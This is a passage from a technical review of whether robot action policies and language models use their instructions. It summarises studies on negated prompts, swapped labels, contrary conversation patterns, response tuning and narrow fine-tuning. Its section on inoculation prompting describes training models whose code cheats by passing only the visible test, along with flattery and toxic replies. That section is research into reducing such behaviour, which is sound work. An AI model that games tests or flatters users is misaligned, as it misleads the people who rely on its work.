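They use this to argue that the language layers can be small. The first inequality holds if f(v) keeps everything the image reveals about the action, which a good first stage should roughly achieve. It can fail if f(v) loses information about which objects were present, because the instruction could then supply that information and would become more useful. When the inequality holds, two-stage training adds no new reason to use the instruction and only stops the visual part of the model from using up the small incentive that exists.

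Results on two datasets fit this reading. To estimate H(ℓ | v), Xu and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the instruction from a random frame. The entropy of its predictions was 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ on LIBERO's Object suite and 7.2 × 10⁻² on their own pick-and-place data, which has 75 instructions and randomly chosen targets. Both figures may be too low, since an overconfident classifier would also produce low entropy. After training on LIBERO, BayesVLA succeeded in only 10% of trials that asked for a different object in a familiar scene, compared with 1% for π0.5. Xu and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the limited variety of instructions. On their own data, BayesVLA succeeded in 84% of trials with familiar objects and 56% with new ones, compared with 48% and 38% for π0.5.

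Because BayesVLA uses a specialised grasping model, it is hard to attribute all of this to the training order. *APT*, published in June 2026 by an overlapping team, tests the effect of training order more cleanly. Its first stage trains a small action model on images while the vision-language model stays frozen. The second stage inserts new layers, adds the instruction as an input and continues training the action model, including the part from the first stage. On the same kind of pick-and-place task, the paper separately varies the number of stages and whether the action loss can alter the vision-language model.

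| Training | Familiar objects | New objects | New containers | New objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, vision-language model protected | 90% | 58% | 40% | 40% |
| One stage, everything trained | 88% | 56% | 66% | 34% |
| Two stages, vision-language model protected | 96% | 74% | 90% | 62% |
| Two stages, everything trained | 98% | 84% | 92% | 58% |

Using two stages improved results in every column, while protecting the vision-language model alone did not reliably help. This is good evidence that a randomly initialised action model was part of the problem. On a real robot arm, APT picked and placed new objects in 17 of 20 trials, compared with 11 for π0.5.

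The opposite order can also work. *LA4VLA* cuts demonstrations into short movements, labels each with a description such as "lower the object", and pretrains a policy on the descriptions and the robot's joint state without any images. The policy can't infer the task from an image, so it has to rely mainly on the description to predict the movement. Policies pretrained this way did better after fine-tuning than policies pretrained on ordinary robot data, and combining the two kinds of data worked better still. Since both orders help, the order may matter less than having a stage in which the visual shortcut is harmless or impossible.

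### Following the instruction to the wrong place

*APT* also independently tests LangForce on LIBERO-PRO, a harder version of LIBERO. Some trials move the objects without changing the instruction, while others change the requested object without changing the scene. Averaged over the four suites, π0.5 succeeded in 21% of trials with moved objects and 1% with changed requests. LangForce succeeded in 7% and 21%, and the best version of APT in 27% and 28%. *APT* suggests that LangForce ties actions so closely to language that the policy neglects the visual cues it needs when the layout changes. The comparison does not include LangForce's own base model without the new loss, so some of the difference from π0.5 may not come from the loss.

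Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, describe a failure that would produce this pattern, although they did not test LangForce. They moved objects or changed the request in five LIBERO Object tasks and recorded where six VLAs first closed the gripper. When the request changed, three of the models went to the scene's usual target. The other three, π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5, went to the place where the newly requested object had been during training, even though it was now somewhere else. (Other tests on this suite found π0.5 mostly going for the old object, so the result probably depends on the scenes and requests chosen.)

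A policy that uses the instruction to look up a memorised location changes its actions with the request, so it is not instruction-blind. Its actions are also correct on the training data, where the objects stay in their usual places. It can therefore have as high a log ratio as a policy that finds the object in the image, so raising the log ratio on such data does not favour the better policy.

### Can a loss supply what the data lack?

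If every training scene comes with only one instruction, no loss computed from a policy's predictions can distinguish a policy that uses the instruction from one that ignores it. A loss on the internal activations, or a design that limits how much image information can influence movement, can still favour one of the two. But the data don't include the correct behaviour for a different instruction in the same scene, so the model has to get that knowledge from somewhere else.

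A policy can learn some of the links between words and objects by seeing different scenes. If one kitchen always comes with the instruction "pick up the mug" and another with "pick up the bowl", the instruction's entropy given the scene, H(ℓ | v), is zero in both. But the two kitchens together link "mug" and "bowl" to their objects. A policy that learned these links could follow either instruction in a third kitchen that has both objects. The conditional mutual information doesn't measure this because it is calculated separately for each scene.

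The rest has to come from pretraining, and Zhang and colleagues' comparison suggests that this matters a great deal. The three π models were built on the same vision-language model, PaliGemma, and fine-tuned on the same LIBERO demonstrations. In PaliGemma, the attention from an object's name follows the object when it moves. π0.5 kept this ability through its robot pretraining, which also included ordinary vision-language data, while π0 and π0-FAST lost it before the LIBERO fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues then blocked the direct route from the instruction to the action, leaving only the route through the image. With this block, π0.5 reached the moved object in 64 of 200 trials, up from 29. π0 never reached it with the block, presumably because it had already lost the ability to follow the object.

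π0.5 also depends on its instruction where the fine-tuning data gave it no reason to. With unreadable instructions, Xie and Alanwar found that its success on the Object suite fell to between 62% and 72%, although the scene identifies the task.

More pretraining does not always help. *APT* found that its policy handled new objects markedly worse without large-scale robot pretraining. But when Xu and colleagues pretrained BayesVLA's language layers on more varied instructions, the model's success rate on changed LIBERO requests stayed at 10%.

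Lian and colleagues started every experiment from a pretrained vision-language model, so their results cannot show whether LangForce would work without one. The loss most likely improves performance by helping the model keep and use what it already knows about words, which would also explain why the model can still solve a mathematics problem after robot training. They describe ambiguous training scenes, in which the image does not reveal the task, as the fundamental solution, and recommend their loss for the large amount of existing data that lacks such scenes. *LangGap* (2026) illustrates the work needed to create ambiguous training data. It adds 59 tasks to existing LIBERO scenes by changing only the instruction, provides about 150 scripted demonstrations for each of 16 of them, and keeps the other 43 for testing.

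## Tests of whether language models read their instructions

Researchers test whether a robot uses its instruction by keeping the scene fixed, changing the instruction and watching where the arm goes. The same test works on a language model, but the results are harder to interpret. A language model that answers wrongly after the instruction changes may not have used the instruction, like an instruction-blind robot. It may also have misread the instruction, used it but still followed a stronger pattern in the prompt or its training, or lacked the ability to do what the user wanted. A single accuracy score doesn't distinguish these four failures, which call for different remedies.

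### Taking the task description away

Two early studies used Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of more than 800 tasks in English, each with a written definition and some worked examples. A model trains on about 750 of the tasks and then attempts 119 new ones.

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, trained one copy of T5, a 770-million-parameter language model, on the original task definitions and another on stripped-down definitions. The stripped-down definition was only a list of the permitted labels for classification tasks, and it was empty for free-text tasks. On new tasks with definitions in the same form as in training, the two models scored almost the same, whether they had trained on 10 examples per task or 800.

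Much of what T5 learned was the format of the answers. Before training, it got 12.8% of the classification questions right. After training on one example per task it got 43%, largely because it now answered with a permitted label 97% of the time, up from 27%. Choosing permitted labels at random gives 42.6%. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%. (A model doesn't need instructions to learn a format, which is also the idea behind response tuning, or training on the responses alone.)

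This is weaker evidence that models ignore their instructions than it seems, because each prompt also had two worked examples, which often reveal the task. And since each model trained on its own version of the data, the comparison shows how little the definitions add in this dataset, much like Thomason and colleagues' tests of navigation agents with one input blanked out. It doesn't show how a model trained on full definitions uses them. Kung and Peng came closer to testing that with Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model already tuned on varied instructions from elsewhere, which they did not train further. Replacing the full definitions with stripped-down ones cut its score on free-text tasks from 44.4 to 34.8 out of 100, but its classification accuracy only from 45.1% to 41.7%. So Alpaca did use the definitions, mostly where no list of labels hinted at the task.

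In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) used the same collection and sorted the content of every definition into eight kinds. They then removed one or more kinds at a time and retrained. Removing descriptions of the input hardly changed the scores, which again measure overlap with a reference answer out of 100. Removing everything about the labels lowered them about as much as removing the whole definition. Model size also clearly affected the scores.

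| Model | No definition | Definition with its words shuffled | Full definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-Large (400 million parameters) | 38.6 | 39.7 | 40.2 |
| T5-Large (770 million) | 43.6 | 45.3 | 47.6 |
| T5-XL (3 billion) | 44.3 | 48.6 | 53.6 |

The definition raised the smallest model's score by 1.5 points and the largest model's by 9.4. Kung and Peng's main experiments used the middle size, so their result probably applies more to small models than to instruction tuning in general.

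Yin and colleagues also found that when the label words had already appeared in training, removing the list of labels from the definition made no difference, but removing the explanation of what the labels meant lowered performance by 13.2 points. When the label words were new, removing the list lowered performance by 15.9 points. The models seem to have used whichever part of the definition they couldn't guess, which is hard to explain if they don't read their instructions.

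In another experiment, Yin and colleagues took models trained on full task definitions and deleted phrases from the definitions when doing so didn't lower the model's score. They could remove about 60% of the text, and T5-XL's score rose by around 3 points, though some of that gain may come from keeping only the harmless deletions. A person who knows the format of such tasks could probably skip a lot of the text too.

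### Asking for the wrong answer

Reversing an instruction is a stronger test than removing it, because a model that ignores the change will give a wrong answer. In *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, Jang, Ye and Seo (2022) negated the prompts for nine datasets, for example by asking for an inappropriate ending to a sentence instead of an appropriate one. They tested pretrained models without instruction tuning (GPT-3 and OPT) and models with it (InstructGPT and T0). In every family, larger models did worse on the negated prompts.

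A model's score on negated prompts can fall as it gets better at the task, even if its use of the instruction hasn't changed. If it picks the same option under both prompts and is right x% of the time on the original, it scores (100 − x)% on the negated version, so the negated score falls as x rises. The average of the two scores is more informative. It stayed near 50% for almost every model and method, which is what ignoring the reversal would give. Three 13-year-olds who completed part of the test beat the best method's average by 31.3 points.

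Results on recent models look quite different. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, told Qwen3.5 models of five sizes to choose an incorrect option, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or return twice the answer to a sum. Among the questions a model got right under the normal instruction, their failure rate is the share on which it still gave the normal answer. Counting every question could make a small model look obedient when it would seldom have given the normal answer under any instruction. The smallest model, for example, solved only 8.7% of the problems in one arithmetic dataset.

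On three multiple-choice datasets, the failure rate was 71% to 96% for the model with 0.8 billion parameters and 0.5% to 4% for the one with 27 billion. So larger models now do better on this kind of test, although on that arithmetic dataset the 27-billion-parameter model failed more often than the 9-billion one. A low failure rate doesn't prove that a model followed its instructions. A model that picked one of four options at random would fail only 25% of the time, and a model that returned a wrong number instead of the doubled one would not count as failing.

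### Unusual labels and altered answers

In *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) varied how far the instruction went against a model's habits. Using nine two-class datasets, they told the model which word to output for each class. For film reviews, the words could be the usual "positive" and "negative", arbitrary ones such as "foo" and "bar", or the usual ones swapped, so that the correct output for a favourable review was "negative".

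The arbitrary words are a useful control because models haven't learned to associate "foo" with good reviews, so they have to read the instruction to label reviews correctly and consistently. The strongest models of the time, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, did almost as well with arbitrary words as with the usual ones. With swapped labels, ChatGPT and GPT-4 both averaged about 50%, the same as guessing.

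The models weren't guessing, though. On film reviews, the swap lowered GPT-4's score by only 5 points and ChatGPT's not at all. On SICK, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, it lowered GPT-4's score by 99 points and ChatGPT's by 96, so both must have given the usual label almost every time. Li and colleagues suspect that the swap is harder to carry out on sentence pairs because they take more reasoning. Prompting the models to think step by step helped a lot on such tasks, but GPT-4's average over all nine datasets was still 24.3 points below its score with the usual labels.

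A model that can apply swapped labels to reviews can evidently read the instruction, so something else must explain why it fails on sentence pairs. Xie and Alanwar's OpenVLA-OFT policy was similarly uneven across scenes, but its training data could readily explain that.

Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Instruction-following Abilities of Language Models using Knowledge Tasks*, asked models to answer a multiple-choice question and then alter the answer, for example by printing it backwards or adding one if it was a number. The models could reason before answering. GPT-4o scored 81% when it only had to give the correct option's letter, and its score fell by an average of 29 points when it had to alter the answer. Llama 3.1 405B scored 83% and fell by 34 points. Smaller models lost a larger share of their scores, up to 90%.

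Much of this could be a lack of ability. Spelling a phrase backwards is hard for a model that processes text in chunks of several letters, and the scoring allowed no errors. Instructions that take no skill are therefore a better test of whether a model reads them. When the instruction was to print the text of the correct option instead of its letter, GPT-4o lost 4 points and Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters lost 20. Some instructions did not apply to the question, such as adding one to an answer that wasn't a number, and most of these still lowered the strongest models' scores by 10% to 15%.

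Murthy and colleagues automatically sorted about 80% of the errors into knowledge errors and instruction-following errors. This separates a model that doesn't know the answer from one that fails to apply the instruction to it correctly. But a model that alternates capital and lowercase letters correctly, starting with the wrong case, is also counted as making an instruction-following error, even though it clearly used the instruction.

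### When earlier replies break the instruction

A conversation can also create a habit within a few turns. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026), the user's first message gives a standing instruction, such as to answer every question with "USA". The researchers then write assistant replies that all break the instruction in the same way, for instance by answering "EU". After 1 to 50 of these replies, the model answers a new question on its own.

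Five of the 16 instructions asked for a fixed word or phrase. Eight asked for a type of response, such as a translation into Russian when all the earlier replies were in French, or code in JavaScript when they were in Python. The other three were follow-up instructions. Each of 13 models got 420 trials per instruction. The table gives the share of trials in which the model followed the instruction, and the number of contrary replies at which that share first fell to half or less.

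| Model | Fixed phrase: followed | Replies until half | Type of response: followed | Replies until half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never | 70% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26% | 3 | 32% | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | 2 | 22% | 3 |
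| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4% | 2 | 42% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes 4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

The percentages average over twelve conversation lengths, half of which had eight or fewer contrary replies, so a different choice of lengths would give different figures. Even so, general ability didn't predict which models resisted the pattern with fixed phrases, and the best performer by far was an open model from 2024. Camassa and Shiller don't know why the Llama models did so well, but suggest that Meta may have put more weight on obeying standing instructions in training. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may behave differently from those in the table.

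Compliance also depended on what the instruction said, and for some models the effect was very large. Opus 4.6 followed the instruction in 87% of trials when the required phrase was true or agreeable ("The earth is round", "I love being helpful") and the contrary replies said the opposite. It followed the instruction in only 6% when the phrases were swapped, so its 49% average with fixed phrases is a poor guide to how it behaved. Swapping the phrases also made the contrary pattern more attractive, so these trials can't show whether the model resisted the instruction or preferred the pattern.

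Camassa and Shiller used three follow-up instructions to find out why fixed phrases were harder. One told the model to label each question "science" or "humanities", so it had to read the question but reply with a single word. The other two told it to ignore the question and write a few sentences about animals or geography. GPT-5.2 followed the labelling instruction in 17% of trials and the other two in 79% and 94%. Gemma 3 27B showed the same tendency, at 20% for labelling and about 40% for the sentences. Camassa and Shiller conclude that varied replies help a model follow the instruction, probably because the internal mechanisms that copy repeated text have less to copy, though they didn't test this by examining the models' internals. The explanation fits only two of the three models, since Llama 3.3 showed the opposite pattern, at 93% for labelling and 51% and 73% for the sentences.

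Each contrary reply also moves the instruction further back in the conversation, and the design included no equally long conversations without a pattern for comparison. But distance alone can't explain GPT-5.2's failures with fixed phrases, because it followed the instruction far more often when the replies were a few sentences long than when they were one word, even though longer replies push the instruction back further.

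Three changes made models more robust:

- Reasoning before the answer raised GPT-5.2's rate with fixed phrases to 64%, from 10% or 17% (the paper gives both figures), and Hermes 4's from 2% to 68%.
- Preference optimisation raised OLMo 3.1's rate from 4% to 11% with fixed phrases and from 4% to 22% with types of response. A further stage of reinforcement learning added nothing.
- Warning the model that someone else had written the earlier replies helped five of the six models tested, and took Gemma 3 12B from 14% to 54%. Llama 3.3 fell from 100% to 52%. Camassa and Shiller put this down to noise from the smaller number of trials, but it seems too large for that.

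Asking a model whether it will follow an instruction is not a reliable way to find out whether it will. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the instruction in 14% of trials but followed it in 93%. Asking also changed behaviour, lowering Sonnet 4.6's compliance rate from 41% to 14% and raising GPT-5.2's from 10% to 33%.

### Telling the failures apart

Hermes 4's written reasoning shows how different failures can produce the same score. In one trial, after 43 replies in French, it wrote that the user had asked for Russian but must have done so by mistake, and it answered in French. This is a misreading, or at least a doubtful guess about what the user wanted. In another trial, it wrote that the earlier "EU" replies were wrong and that every answer from then on should be "USA", but it still answered "EU". It had interpreted the instruction correctly but followed the pattern of earlier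 replies instead. These appear to be different problems, although written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what a model computes.

A single later sentence can lead a model to misread an instruction. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told Qwen2.5-14B to interpret one word as another, for example "letter" as "mouse", and had it complete a sentence about a cat chasing something small and grey. Across 870 word pairs, the instruction raised the average probability of the redefined word from 0% to 59%. Adding an ordinary sentence about a mouse made the usual word more probable again. The added sentences had almost no effect without the redefinition, so the model was combining them with the instruction. This isn't obviously wrong, since someone who uses "letter" to mean "mouse" and then says "mouse" leaves the listener in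 some doubt.

Other cases are plainly errors. In *Superfluous Instruction*, Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025) added phrases to a prompt that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a request to answer "without generating unrelated questions". That phrase lowered the accuracy of FLAN-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, from 53.1% to 18.0% on a multiple-choice benchmark, but the drop was only 1.2 points when "answers" replaced "questions". The model's accuracy here depends strongly on the instruction, but more on individual words than on the meaning. Training the model to react more to changes in the instruction could make such errors worse.

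A well-designed benchmark can distinguish failure to understand an instruction from inability to carry it out. In *Find the Intention of Instruction*, Moon, Seo and colleagues (2024) gave models a text and four instructions, and asked which instruction had produced the text. They recorded how often a model picked any of the four, which shows that it understood the request, and how often it picked the right one. On the hardest set, where the instructions differed in details such as a word count, GPT-4o almost always understood the request, picking one of the four 97.9% of the time, but it picked the right one only 48.7% of the time. Mistral-7B picked one of the four only 31.1% of the time. When models failed to pick one, they sometimes carried out a listed instruction instead.

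Researchers need the output's probability without the instruction to tell whether a model doesn't use its instruction or uses it but still follows a stronger pattern. Suppose that after eight replies of "EU", a model gives "USA" a probability of 0.01% without the instruction and 10% with it. The instruction has a large effect, with a log ratio of about 10 bits, but "EU" is still the most probable reply, so the model scores zero. Camassa and Shiller's main results use only the most probable reply, and they ran no conversations without the instruction, so their lowest scores could come from either failure. A simpler check is to weaken the competing pattern and see whether the model then follows the instruction, as Li and colleagues did with their arbitrary labels.

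The failure most like the robots' shortcut is a language model not using its instruction. Even for robots, the line between using and not using an instruction isn't perfectly sharp, since in Jiang and colleagues' tests the instruction reached the model but didn't control the arm.

The contrary conversations are closer to the case of the robot whose instruction changes halfway through a task. By then, what has already happened is a very good predictor of what comes next. After eight answers of "EU", the ninth is usually "EU" too, and language models learn this kind of pattern before any instruction tuning. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested OLMo 3 models on worked examples that all had the same answer, followed by a question with a different one. The 7-billion-parameter model scored close to 0% on a letter-counting version throughout pretraining. The 32-billion-parameter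 model solved such questions more often, but could suddenly go back to copying the answer from the examples.

The clearest case of the robots' shortcut in a language model comes from Jang and colleagues, who tried to fix the problem with negated prompts by fine-tuning small OPT models on those prompts alone. Scores on the negated prompts rose, scores on the original prompts fell, and the average stayed near 50%. The models had apparently learned to choose wrong answers whichever prompt they got. Every training example for a task called for a wrong answer, so the models could fit the data without using the word that negated the prompt.

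## Instruction following learned without instructions

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models without instructions, and the models still followed instructions fairly well. If models ignore whatever their training data don't require them to use, as Jang and colleagues' models did, these models should have ignored instructions altogether. The result is probably the best reason to doubt that language models need the grounding remedies used for robots.

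### Training on responses alone

Hewitt and colleagues used LIMA, a collection of 1,030 instructions with carefully chosen responses. For response tuning, they replaced every instruction with an empty string, so the training data did not show which response belongs to which instruction. They tuned two pretrained 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and OLMo, in this way and tested them with instructions as usual.

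A language model judged each model's responses against those of the same pretrained model after ordinary instruction tuning on LIMA. Win rates were corrected for length, and 50% would mean equal quality. After response tuning, Llama 2 won 43.3% of the comparisons and OLMo 43.7%. Without any fine-tuning, they won 2.4% and 4.7%.

Fewer than 10% of LIMA's responses begin by restating the request. These restatements could indirectly teach a model the link between requests and responses, but OLMo still won 43.3% of comparisons after Hewitt and colleagues removed most of them. A model could also learn this link in pretraining, where many developers now include instruction data. OLMo's developers did not do so intentionally, though ordinary web text contains plenty of questions followed by answers.

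*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) reports similar results with four newer models and three datasets. Human raters found 81% to 97% of the response-tuned models' answers acceptable, depending on the model and dataset. The range was 86% to 99% for instruction-tuned models and 1% to 6% for models without fine-tuning.

Their experiment with refusals is more informative. They mixed 100 to 500 refusals of unsafe requests into 1,000 ordinary responses, again leaving out the instructions. The models refused unsafe requests at rates approaching those of instruction-tuned models, without refusing many more of the harmless requests that sounded similar. A model that had learned only how common refusals are would have refused safe and unsafe requests equally often. The refusals included reasons, which hinted at which requests were unsafe,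 but the models still had to recognise such requests without having seen one in fine-tuning.

Response tuning did worse than instruction tuning on detailed requirements. On a benchmark that splits each instruction into separate requirements, Llama 3.1 8B met 69% of them after response tuning and 77% after instruction tuning. One instruction asked for exam questions, each followed by keywords separated by semicolons. The response-tuned model put the keywords before the questions and used commas instead of semicolons.

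### Conditioning that the model already had

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model can already match responses to instructions, but gives some other continuation, such as another instruction, a higher probability than any good response. To test this, they drew two instruction-response pairs at random and checked whether the model, given the first instruction, assigned a higher probability to that instruction's response than to the other one. Llama 2 did so in 80.4% of cases before any fine-tuning and in 77.4% after instruction tuning. These figures probably understate the model's ability to match responses to instructions, because a short response tends to be more probable than a long one under any instruction. Comparing the probability of the same response under two different instructions would avoid this problem.

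They also made Llama 2 follow instructions without any training, using three handwritten rules. One makes the response more likely to end as it gets longer. Another penalises words that the response has already used. The last raises or lowers the probabilities of 15 particular words by fixed amounts. The new probability of the next word w after the text x is

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

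where p_base is the pretrained model's probability and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. With the rules, Llama 2 won 24.4% of its comparisons with the instruction-tuned model. Removing any one rule reduced this to between 10.4% and 16.3%.

None of these rules depends on the instruction. If r(w) is the total score that the rules give to w, then for any two candidate words w and u,

log [p(w | x) / p(u | x)] = log [p_base(w | x) / p_base(u | x)] + r(w) − r(u)

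For a given partial response, the difference r(w) − r(u) between two words w and u is the same whatever the instruction. Changing the instruction therefore shifts their relative odds by exactly as much as it did in the pretrained model. All the conditioning on the instruction comes from pretraining, and the rules just make suitable responses probable enough to appear. The quality was uneven, however. Hewitt and colleagues show three sample responses and consider only one a really good answer.

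Robot policies usually inherit much less instruction-following ability from pretraining than language models do. Lian and colleagues' policy trained without language mostly failed on LIBERO's Goal suite. It received no instructions during the test either, but they would hardly have helped, because nothing in its training had linked words to movements. A language model's pretraining includes many requests followed by suitable replies, and its output is also text. Neither model needs instructions to fit its fine-tuning data, but the language model already uses them. The difference is one of degree, since Xie and Alanwar's robot policy also kept using its instructions when a coloured square had made them redundant.

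### Fine-tuning on a single task

Response tuning still shows the model a wide variety of good responses. To test whether the model needs that variety, Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained models on one narrow task at a time, this time including the inputs. The poetry inputs, for example, all had the form "Write a poem called X".

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2: wins against instruction-tuned model | OLMo: wins against instruction-tuned model |
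|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Varied responses, no instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Models trained on a single task mostly didn't apply it to every instruction. A model trained on mathematics answered other kinds of questions in ordinary prose, though it often added four hash signs and a number, as in its training answers. It used the full mathematical style only for instructions that resembled the training problems.

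The model trained on chess was the exception. When asked how the US states got their names, it wrote out a chess game, and it did the same for almost every other instruction. This was about as close as the experiments came to an instruction-blind language model. The chess inputs gave only the players' ratings, which are little help in predicting the moves, but that can't be the whole explanation because the response-tuned models had no inputs at all and still followed instructions. Hewitt and colleagues suspect the cause is that the openings vary so little. If nearly every training response begins with one of a few moves, a general preference for those moves fits the data well, and the model may carry it over to unrelated instructions.

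### Fine-tuning on damaged instructions

In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) damaged the instructions instead of removing them. They fine-tuned pretrained models on about 123,000 examples and damaged instructions in six ways, including adding misspellings and deleting or shuffling a quarter of the words. Llama 3.1 70B scored 82.0% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, after training with every instruction damaged, and 82.3% after training with intact ones. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 78.6% with damaged instructions and 78.1% with intact ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 58.0% on GSM8K after training on instructions with all their words in random order, and 56.0% after training on intact ones, a difference well within random variation.

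These results fit the idea that models inherit their conditioning, but they are weak evidence for it. A shuffled instruction still contains all its words, and the accompanying text often reveals the task. Instruction tuning also made little difference to scores on these benchmarks. For example, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 55.8% on GSM8K without any fine-tuning. The test prompts include worked examples, which show the model what to do. A benchmark with explicit requirements, such as a word limit or a set format, would be more likely to reveal any harm.

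### What narrow fine-tuning overwrites

Models that already follow instructions lose much more on such a benchmark after narrow fine-tuning. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) taught three small instruction-tuned models new facts, using 9,600 short-answer questions from either biomedical articles or technical documents. They then tested the models on IFEval, whose requirements a program can check. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, fell from 71% to 9% after the biomedical training, and the average loss across models and subjects was 45 points. MMLU scores, which were based on the probabilities of the answer options rather than on written answers, fell by an average of only 0.4 points.

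Most of the damage coincided with shorter answers. The median response to an IFEval prompt fell from 190 words to 20. Asked for a letter, all in lowercase, urging a friend to vote, SmolLM3 wrote: "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." It still responded to the subject of the request but ignored the required form. The training questions varied in subject but presumably always called for the same kind of short answer. If so, the model kept responding to the parts of a prompt that its new training rewarded it for using, and largely stopped responding to the rest.

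Shi and colleagues' results are consistent with the single-task experiments. Hewitt and colleagues started from pretrained models that seldom gave a usable answer, so even narrow training could improve them. Most of the resulting models still lost more than three quarters of their comparisons with an instruction-tuned model. Falling to that level would be a serious decline for a model that already follows instructions well.

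General instruction tuning may have a milder effect of this kind. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning (2024)* examined three instruction-tuning datasets and found that few examples depend on the context in the user's prompt. It suggests that models therefore learn to give the user's text less weight. Marking the examples that depend on context improved performance on tasks that require using context.

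Training with a single fixed instruction is a more direct test, but its results are hard to interpret. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, with the same instruction in all 10,000 examples. Choi then gave the models ten rewordings of the instruction and measured how much the ranking scores varied. The standard deviation fell by 54% to 71% in the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but did not change reliably in the 8-billion-parameter model. Less variation is desirable if the models understand that the rewordings mean the same thing, but the scores would also vary less if the models had begun to ignore the instruction.

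### Prompts that request unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting is a training method that depends on the model's use of its instructions. Ordinary fine-tuning on programming solutions that produce the right output only for the test shown in the prompt would teach a model to cheat. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) instead add an instruction to cheat in this way to each training prompt, and leave the instruction out when they use the model. In their experiments, the model learned to program and cheated less than after ordinary fine-tuning. They obtained similar results for flattery, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

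Their explanation is that training changes a model less if the instruction already produces the behaviour. In a simplified form,

change in behaviour without the instruction ≈ k(T* − Tₛ)

Here T* is how often the behaviour occurs under the instruction after training, Tₛ is how often it occurred under the instruction before training, and k is the share of the change that carries over to ordinary prompts. If T* is 100% and the instruction already made the model cheat 80% of the time, training can add at most 20 points to the rate of cheating on ordinary prompts when k is 1. In four of the five cases Wichers and colleagues checked, instructions that produced more of the behaviour before training also gave better protection, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. Xie and Alanwar explained in much the same way why the coloured square didn't affect their policy's behaviour.

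The protection may not last, however. When every example includes the request to cheat, a model that always cheats fits the data as well as one that cheats only on request. The model could therefore learn the robots' shortcut, and it avoids doing so only because it already responds to the request. In preliminary experiments on programming and on replies to Reddit posts, longer training made inoculation less effective. Wichers and colleagues suspect that training overrides the model's initial understanding of the prompt. In the LessWrong discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, Wichers says the model may be learning to ignore the prompt.

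Adding such an instruction to clean data is riskier in principle, because the prompt asks for bad behaviour and the response is good, so each example trains the model to disregard the instruction. Wichers and colleagues tested this with Qwen 2 7B. Compared with training on the same clean data without the instruction, adding it lowered IFEval scores for the Reddit data but not for the programming data. The programming runs lasted only about 50 to 200 steps, which may explain the difference, though the content of the data could matter too.

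A model can also keep reacting to a prompt after it has stopped using the prompt's full meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms (2026)* tested a version of the method that uses an invented word for a "quarantine" setting. After fine-tuning, models often still gave misaligned answers when prompts negated the quarantine instruction, though the effect varied widely between training runs. The model seems to have learned to respond to the word more than to the sentence around it.

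### When the shortcut could return

A language model already uses its instructions before fine-tuning, so it does not become instruction-blind just because the data allow it to ignore them. The risk arises when fine-tuning is narrow enough for the model to fit the data without using some part of the instruction, and strong enough to overwrite the conditioning it inherited. No threshold is known, and a model can lose one kind of conditioning while keeping another, as SmolLM3 did with form and subject.

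Gentler training reduces the damage but may also teach the model less. When Shi and colleagues trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, scores on five general benchmarks dropped by an average of 13.7 points instead of 28.1. But correct answers about the new facts also rose by only 5.1 points instead of 15.2.

Their own method worked better. Before fine-tuning, the model answers 9,600 general instructions, and these answers become additional training data. The loss is

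L = L_facts + 0.25 · KL(p₀ ‖ p)

where L_facts is the ordinary loss on the new answers and the KL term measures how far the model's word probabilities p have moved from the original model's probabilities p₀ on the saved responses. The average loss on general benchmarks fell to 2.4 points, and the models learned the new facts about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning.

The penalty's effect depended heavily on which text it was applied to. Applying it to the new factual answers hardly helped, and IFEval scores still fell by an average of 43 points. Applying it to text the model had generated without any prompt reduced the drop to 14 points, and applying it to the model's answers to general instructions reduced it to about 3.

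## Swapped instructions as negatives in preference training

Replaying a model's old answers protects the conditioning it already has. Preference training offers a way to add more. For an instruction x with a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, DPO minimises

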